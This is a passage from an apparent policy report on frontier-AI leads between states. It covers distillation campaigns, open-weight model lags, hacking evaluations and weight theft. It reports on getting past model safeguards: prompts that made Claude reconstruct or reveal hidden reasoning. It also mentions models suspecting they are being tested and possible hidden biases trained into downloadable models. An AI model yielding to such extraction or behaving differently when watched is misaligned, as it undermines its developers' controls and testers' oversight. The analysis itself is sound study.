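Secrecy would also limit testing. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of them, though Anthropic judged the flaw minor. More worryingly, Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A state that kept such a model inside one office would have few chances to see how it behaves in ordinary work.

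The state could reduce this problem by giving a few outside testers security clearance. Help Net Security reported that the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, both tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Replacing the feedback from millions of users would be harder. Their complaints help a company find faults in how a model reads documents or uses tools. They would help much less in finding out whether it misjudges threats between states, because few users ask it to plan such a threat and then see what happens.

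A cheaper policy would be to use each new model in secret before selling it, which would preserve most of the revenue and feedback. If every release followed the dates of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, rivals would wait 105 days. If the lead state took three months to put each model into use, as in the earlier example with models A and B, its leaders would have about two weeks with it before the rival could buy it. The rival would then need time to put the model into use itself. If the company skipped the partner-only stage, and 42 days of internal use were typical, the rival could buy the model before the lead state's leaders had started using it.

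## How much of a model's ability can be copied from its answers?

A rival that can buy a model's answers can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. The seller cannot watch, alter or switch off the new model. Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

### What the student sees

A language model writes one token at a time, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Suppose the teacher is finishing the sentence "The rival's troops will probably ..." and gives 60% to "stay", 35% to "withdraw" and 5% to "advance". The student gives the same words 70%, 20% and 10%.

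In the fullest form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made popular in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student sees all the teacher's probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far apart the two models are. A common choice is:

L = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ means a sum over all tokens. In the example, the loss is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), or about 0.07. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

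A paid service usually returns only the text. If the teacher writes "stay", the student's loss is −ln q("stay"), which is 0.36 here and shrinks as the student gives that word a higher probability. This one answer doesn't reveal that the teacher gave withdrawal a much higher probability than an advance. If the rival asks repeatedly, the teacher will write "withdraw" about 35% of the time, and the student will drift towards the same probabilities as before. The rival can therefore get the same information from text, but more slowly. Even after a hundred answers, its estimate of the 5% probability of an advance would typically be off by about two percentage points.

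A thief with the model's weights could see the probability it gives every possible next token, which would make it cheaper to train a smaller copy that runs on fewer chips.

### Reasoning, cleaning and grading

A teacher model's final answers are often the least useful part of its output. A model told only that a private threat has a 35% chance of working learns little about how to estimate the next one. It learns more from the teacher's reasoning, such as how it weighed the rival's reserves against its leader's fear of looking weak. Many American developers therefore hide these reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

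The teacher can also clean the student's training data. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to remove duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors from the data they use to train their own. The student benefits from the teacher's ability to spot errors and junk even if it trains on none of the teacher's writing.

Grading may matter most for training an advisor. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good attempts at a task, requires a way to judge those attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but a strategy memo has no single correct answer to check against. The rival could have its own model write eight memos about the border crisis, then pay to have a stronger model score each one on whether it considered a private threat, included consulting the allies and named the signs of failure. Training would then make the rival's model more likely to write memos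 like those with the highest scores. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

### What experiments have found

DeepSeek tested this with its own model, R1, as the teacher and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from R1, without reinforcement learning. On one test, the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. DeepSeek also gave the larger student's starting model extensive reinforcement learning without R1's answers. That version scored only 47.0%, so for a model of that size, copying a strong teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

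A far smaller set of examples can also work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on reasoning traces that Google's Gemini had produced for those questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. It raised the Qwen model's score from 8 of the 30 AIME problems to 15, while Gemini solved 18. Training on 1,000 random questions instead gave 11, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, but careful selection made 1,000 questions roughly as useful as all 59,000.

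A thousand examples probably didn't teach the student much mathematics. The researchers suspect that the Qwen model had already learned the skill in its original training and that the traces mainly taught it to use it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. Another Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards, still improved by about 21 points on a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Other families of models mostly didn't improve with random rewards. Some of the gains from distillation in Qwen models may therefore come from abilities the student already had, and a rival with a weaker starting model would gain less from the same answers.

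A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments on training data for reasoning and found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained models of up to 12.6 billion weights and found that a student can do worse when its teacher is too far ahead of it. They also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough data and computing power, which suggests that distillation helps a rival short of chips more than one that has plenty. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the advantage may disappear at a very different point for frontier models.

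### Can the student pass its teacher?

A model can outperform those it learns from in some conditions. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that favours the moves they most often agree on avoids many of those mistakes. A model trained the same way on games between players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, apparently because their games varied less.

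A rival could do something similar by training a model on answers from several companies' models, keeping those that prove correct, and adding practice of its own. However, averaging the models' answers doesn't remove a mistake they all make. If every American model overestimates how rationally leaders will act, a model trained on their answers probably will too. The lead state's staff might even use faults they have already seen in their own advisor to predict the rival's advice.

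Distillation alone also can't keep a rival ahead of a developer that keeps improving, because the rival has to wait for each new teacher model. The DeepSeek-R1 paper concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

A model's style is easier to copy than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the small models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models improved little on tests of facts and problem-solving outside the subjects their training data covered. Reasoning has since proved much easier to copy than that paper suggested. Even so, a head of government could still mistake a fluent memo from a copied model for a sound one, much as those raters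 did.

Strategic judgement is probably harder to copy than mathematics, though none of these experiments tested the advice a cabinet would want. A rival can discard a wrong proof immediately, but it has to wait for events to show that a forecast about an alliance was wrong. It also has to think of the right questions, because a student model trained on ten thousand invented sanctions crises may learn little about a succession struggle inside a friendly monarchy. Long tasks make copying harder still, and CNAS expects a borrowed grader to have very different effects on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and on problems that take 10 million.

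### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published most of the numbers. Its counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appeared in February, and it sent its first count for Alibaba to two senators in a letter dated 10 June. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of a longer Anthropic report.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February and June disclosures | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
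|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | — |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | — | Over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together. All the counts are accusations by Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants tighter chip controls. But Anthropic does describe its evidence, saying it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched details of other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

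Some of the traffic had purposes besides training. Infobae reports that Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning, and used the results to train three versions of Qwen. They also used Claude to help build Alibaba's training systems, which is more like getting engineering help than copying a model.

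The US government made its own accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

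Some details of the advisory are hard to accept. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The campaigns may still be real, but these errors are a reason for caution about the claims that nobody else has confirmed.

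The claim among those that matters most for the length of a lead is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 in July. If the agencies are right, a rival company took less than eight weeks to turn a new model's answers into part of its own product. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills and gave up. If that was the one case, Anthropic's report doesn't support the claim about Moonshot, though Moonshot could have reached Fable through a cloud service that Anthropic can't see into.

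The practice is also older and more open than the accusations suggest. A Reuters review, carried by NDTV in November 2026, covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and expanded them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they contain no instruction for companies to copy American models.

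### How much text did they get?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, cited by CNAS, estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens (800,000 examples averaging 8,000 tokens each). At Fable 5.2's list price, a rival could buy 6.4 billion tokens of answers for about $256,000.

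A third of the larger total would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS says. The three companies' shares were very unequal. At Lambert's rate of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. MiniMax would account for most of the rest. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain over a trillion tokens, although its exchanges may have been shorter.

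The volume of data copied is a poor guide to how much the companies benefit. In the *s1* experiment, a thousand well-chosen examples nearly matched 59,000, while a coding session may send the same files back and forth many times. American defences also remove some of the value. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several that the agencies recommend, including giving less detailed reasoning, varying the style of answers and quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. Sabotaged strategic advice is harder to check than sabotaged mathematics, so a rival might train on it without noticing.

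### Does distillation explain why the gap narrowed?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have gained on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it to Reuters as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but explains why nobody outside these companies can settle the argument. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and comparing the results. Outsiders don't have the starting model, the company's other data or the copied answers, and a full-size test would cost as much as training a leading model. Existing scores don't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because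 coding is easier to copy or because Chinese companies work harder on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues that these companies compete fiercely and wouldn't spend so much on distillation unless it worked. The spending is good evidence that distillation helps, but a company would pay for it even if it saved only a month, as long as it cost less than the alternatives.

The timing counts somewhat against the official's view. SCSP puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". By then most of the narrowing had already happened, and the gap later widened while the campaigns continued. Earlier copying may explain some of the narrowing. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs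 on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. The gap might also have widened further without distillation.

On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese companies months on particular skills such as coding and step-by-step reasoning, but the claim that it is the main cause of their progress is unproven. If Washington is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead considerably, but if the people close to the developers are right, the Chinese companies would slow down for a while and then continue on their own. Blocking American sources might also have less effect than it seems, because once one Chinese company has copied a skill and published its model's weights, the others can copy from that model freely.

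### Replies, laws and talks

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June accusation, according to Euronext, and had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September.

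Some American companies defend distillation too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking politicians not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission (Caixin Global, 2026). Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which the company defends as fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

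American law has few tools against distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls didn't cover it, and Just Security doubts that courts would treat a model's answers as trade secrets. H.R. 8283, a bill to identify, punish and deter such copying, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April 2026, and CNAS still described it as a proposal in June. Just Security recommends starting with trade restrictions on the companies that do the copying and adding sanctions if they continue. These penalties might worry a company that sells abroad, but they would do much less to stop an intelligence agency quietly training an advisor for its own leaders.

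The two governments discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

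### An advisor that outsiders can't question

Distillation requires a model's answers, so a rival can't directly distil an advisor that only the lead state's cabinet can question. Restricting access protects the advisor's special training and its work with secret files, but it does little to protect the advisor's general ability if the developer also sells a closely related model. For example, a rival that distilled Fable would get much of the reasoning used by an advisor built on Mythos, a closely related model.

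The advisor's memos could also leak. A thousand examples were enough to change how a Qwen model did mathematics, and an advisor to a busy cabinet might write a thousand memos in a few weeks. At 5,000 tokens each, they would fit easily on a memory stick. To learn much from them, the rival's model would already need most of the underlying ability, and the memos would have to include the questions and the reasoning. Recommendations alone would teach it little beyond the advisor's writing style, though they would still be useful to the rival as intelligence.

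## How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

Instead of copying a model, a rival can also download one that another company has already trained. As with a distilled model, no seller can watch it, change it or switch it off. But on most tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 only do about as well as closed models released four to eight months earlier. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small.

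### Working out one lag

An open model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and that of the first closed model to match its score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, falls slightly short at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. If no other closed model reached 151.6 between those two releases, K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind when it came out.

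The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI therefore calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the average was four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both figures are based on release dates, so they exclude the time either state needs to put a model into use.

### Why four months and eight points don't match

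Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It estimates that the frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points should take about six and a half months. It also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and by that comparison the mismatch with the gap measured in time looks larger.

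The two figures disagree mainly because they are calculated differently. The gap in points is a subtraction. For the gap in time, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore be counted as caught up when it is probably still worse.

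If this rule counts Kimi K2.6 as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7, its lag would be measured from the release of the next better closed model. If that was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, K2.6 would be 74 days behind at its release instead of 153.

Epoch AI reports that the average lag would rise to six months if the open model's best estimate had to exceed the closed model's. That is close to the six and a half months calculated from the points, and rounding or uneven progress could explain the difference. The six-month figure is the better one for a government deciding whether a downloaded model is as good as last winter's closed one. The four-month figure only measures how much older a closed model must be before it is no longer clearly better than the open one.

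### One model, several lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and estimates of how far it lags depend on the test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines mostly public benchmarks, yaroslavvb found it 3.4 months behind. CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

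In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to take the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Losing track of a plan would matter more in a model used as a strategic advisor.

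DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are even further apart. On the benchmarks its developer chose to report, it looks about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this to all the results at once puts every model on one scale, even though some tasks are much harder than others. CAISI rescales the abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them.

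*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. It measures how long open models took to match an early closed model from each era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

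Other estimates fall in the same range. For Epoch AI, Barry compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks separated tests with public questions from those with private ones.

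| Estimate | Ability tested | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
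| 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Long tasks with tools | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8–6 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | To September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | 7 |
| AISI | Hacking | April to June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking fell from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

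Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time to catch up halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". Three eras are very few for such a claim, and the last fits the pattern only if the count starts with Claude Opus 4.5. Starting with GPT-5.2 instead gives six months, well over half of the previous era's 8.5 months.

Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would be ahead in less than a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

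### Lags are measured backwards

A lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up. The 2026 estimates show how old closed models were when open ones matched them, but they can't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 took four months to match the models that came before those two, but open models may take much longer to match the two themselves.

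Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly a small gap can reopen. In July 2026, Axios reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of website coding. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) had released better models.

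K3 was also further behind on hacking than on that index. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, so the real gap is larger than the difference in steps. In another test, the best American models wrote attacks that took full control of the target for 20 of 41 flaws on average, while K3 did so for none.

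But K3 had reached some earlier milestones quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. A rival that needed only that level of ability would have waited a few months for a model it could download for free, even though the newest closed models were still far ahead.

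By late November 2026 the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. Part of the widening comes from a recent change to the index, which added some tests that count against Chinese models. The article projects that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation. The comparison of 17 benchmarks had already found a lag of about that size on private tests.

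### What distorts the estimates

Developers can make an open model look better by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. This is harder to do with private benchmarks, and open models trail by nearly twice as much on them as on public ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On two tests with unpublished questions, V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on rewriting programs in another language.

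Tuning to the tests is probably only part of the explanation. Many public tests have also become so easy that the best models score nearly 100%, so the scores can't show how much better one of those models is than another. Either way, a government that chose its AI advisor by public scores would tend to overestimate the open model.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own tests. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

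Poor hosting has the opposite effect. The owners of private tests often run Chinese models on other companies' servers so that the developer can't see the questions. Bugs on those servers can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 on cloud chips itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tune its setup to get their best performance.

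Models that only their developer can use are harder to account for, because all the estimates measure the lag from when a closed model appears publicly. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public could buy a model of the same class. If the lead state's leaders had used it from the first day, their advantage over a rival waiting for an equally good open model would have lasted about three and a half months longer than the published lags suggest. Cloutier and colleagues note a longer delay for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after finishing its training.

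Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which their own government could perhaps use, but a third state can download only the models the companies publish.

### Does the lag hold for strategic judgement?

None of these estimates measures how far downloadable models lag in strategic advice. AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, and the general indexes mostly test coding, mathematics, science and puzzles. The closest evidence comes from forecasting, negotiation games and simulated crises.

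ForecastBench ranks open and closed models on the same kinds of questions, so it could in principle show a lag, but the leading scores are very close together. If closed models improved by three points a year, for example, an error of one point in an open model's score would change its estimated lag by four months.

Small open models have forecast surprisingly well after special training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 14 billion weights on about 110,000 forecasting questions, rewarding it according to what happened. When they averaged seven of its forecasts for each question, they got a Brier score of 0.193, statistically indistinguishable from that of OpenAI's o1. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than o1's (events it called 70% likely, for example, happened closer to 70% of the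 time). OpenAI had released o1 about five months before the paper appeared.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an open model with only 8 billion weights, on forecasting questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who will win an election, so OpenForecaster had to come up with the possible answers itself. It matched much larger closed models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

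These experiments suggest that a rival could get good forecasts on ordinary news without a frontier model. They don't show that the forecasting lag is zero, because the closed models had no comparable training and the lead state could train its own better model the same way. News questions also don't cover the conditional forecasts that the border crisis would require.

A rival could also make up some of the difference by running an open model many times. AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both always solved. At list prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. At that ratio, a ministry could get more than 40 forecasts from V4 for the price of one from Opus, and average them to reduce random errors.

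At least one small model has done well at negotiation. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private deals and often break them. Across 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its language model had only 2.7 billion weights, but a separate program planned the moves and set goals for the language model. A rival could get more from a weak model by adding a similar planning program, but a real crisis lacks Diplomacy's fixed rules and the chance to practise over millions of games.

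*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets general models play Diplomacy without special training. It describes the board clearly enough for a model with 24 billion weights to finish matches. Larger models played best, but the smaller ones played adequately. The comparison doesn't separate a model's size from whether anyone can download it, so it doesn't show how many months downloadable models lag behind closed ones.

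Crisis simulations are even less useful for measuring the gap. Payne's nuclear tournament used only closed models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each run a world of eight invented countries. All five escalated, and two of the most violent were Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. The CSIS study of foreign-policy decisions also found both open and closed models among those most inclined to escalate. These tests show a model's tendencies, but because they have no agreed right answers, they can't show which closed model an open one has caught up with.

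A better test would give open and closed models the same documents and software for real crises that began after their training data ended. Each model would forecast the result of the policy that the government chose. Researchers would also need access to older closed models, which companies often retire.

Until someone does this, private benchmarks are probably the best guide. A new crisis is like those tests because developers can't train on the answers in advance. An advisor may also have to follow a plan over many steps, and GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's multi-step network attack than on short tasks. A strategic lag of six to ten months therefore seems more likely than three or four. The lag may still matter little for a decision that depends mostly on secret files.

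### Governments that use open models

Armies were adapting open models well before those models came this close to the frontier. In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that Chinese researchers had built from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and claimed it was roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, without explaining how they had measured this. Llama's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that on a downloaded copy.

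ChatBIT also suggests that the time an army takes to adapt a model adds to the delay. When researchers described ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper, its underlying model was already at least about a year old. An army that takes a year to adapt a model that was six months behind at release will get advice that is a year and a half out of date.

Chinese military researchers have since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters described a system at Xi'an Technological University that used DeepSeek to assess battlefield scenarios. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take a team of human planners 48 hours. Speed alone doesn't show that the assessments were any good.

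The United States uses open models too. Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Scale AI, one of those contractors, built a version called Defense Llama for planning operations and analysing an adversary's weaknesses.

A model that anyone can download may still be untrustworthy. Its developer could train it to favour the developer's country in a few rare situations, and a government would be unlikely to discover this by examining the weights. If the small ally in the border crisis used a model from the rival state, it might get excellent advice on its budget but poor advice on whether to resist. Testing the model on past disputes would catch a crude bias but could easily miss one that appears only in such a crisis.

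### If China stopped publishing its best models

Most of the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese, so other countries' access depends partly on decisions by Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Companies can withhold their models' weights for commercial reasons. According to Epoch AI's list, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services, although it publishes the weights of other Qwen models. Beijing could also forbid publication, for example if it decided that the best models were helping its rivals' armies.

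A ban would have little effect on models already published. As AISI notes, people can copy and redistribute downloaded weights, so no order from Beijing could take back Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A state that already had the files, and enough chips to run them, could still get advice as good as it gets now. But it would fall further behind every month unless another country's companies published something better.

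Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how much further open models would lag without the Chinese ones. In early August 2025, the best Chinese open model on its list, a Qwen3 model, scored 145.8, about four months behind the closed frontier. OpenAI's newly published open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8, a level that its closed model o1 had passed eight months earlier. If gpt-oss-120b was the best open model from outside China, as seems likely, losing the Chinese models would have doubled the lag. American companies have since published newer open models, so the difference may have changed.

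A Chinese ban on releasing downloadable models would do almost nothing to lengthen an American lead over China, because the Chinese government could still use its own companies' models. It could lengthen the American lead over Iran or Russia by several months, as long as China didn't privately give those countries the models.

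## How likely is the theft of a frontier model's weights?

A rival state that expects a serious crisis may not be satisfied with a downloadable model six months behind the frontier, and could try to steal the newest model instead. Theft could give it an exact copy of the lead state's model, including any special training for government work, perhaps before the developer sells anything similar. The chance of success depends mostly on who tries and how well the developer guards its servers.

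### Five classes of attacker

Most work on this question starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists 38 methods of attack and proposes five levels of security. RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

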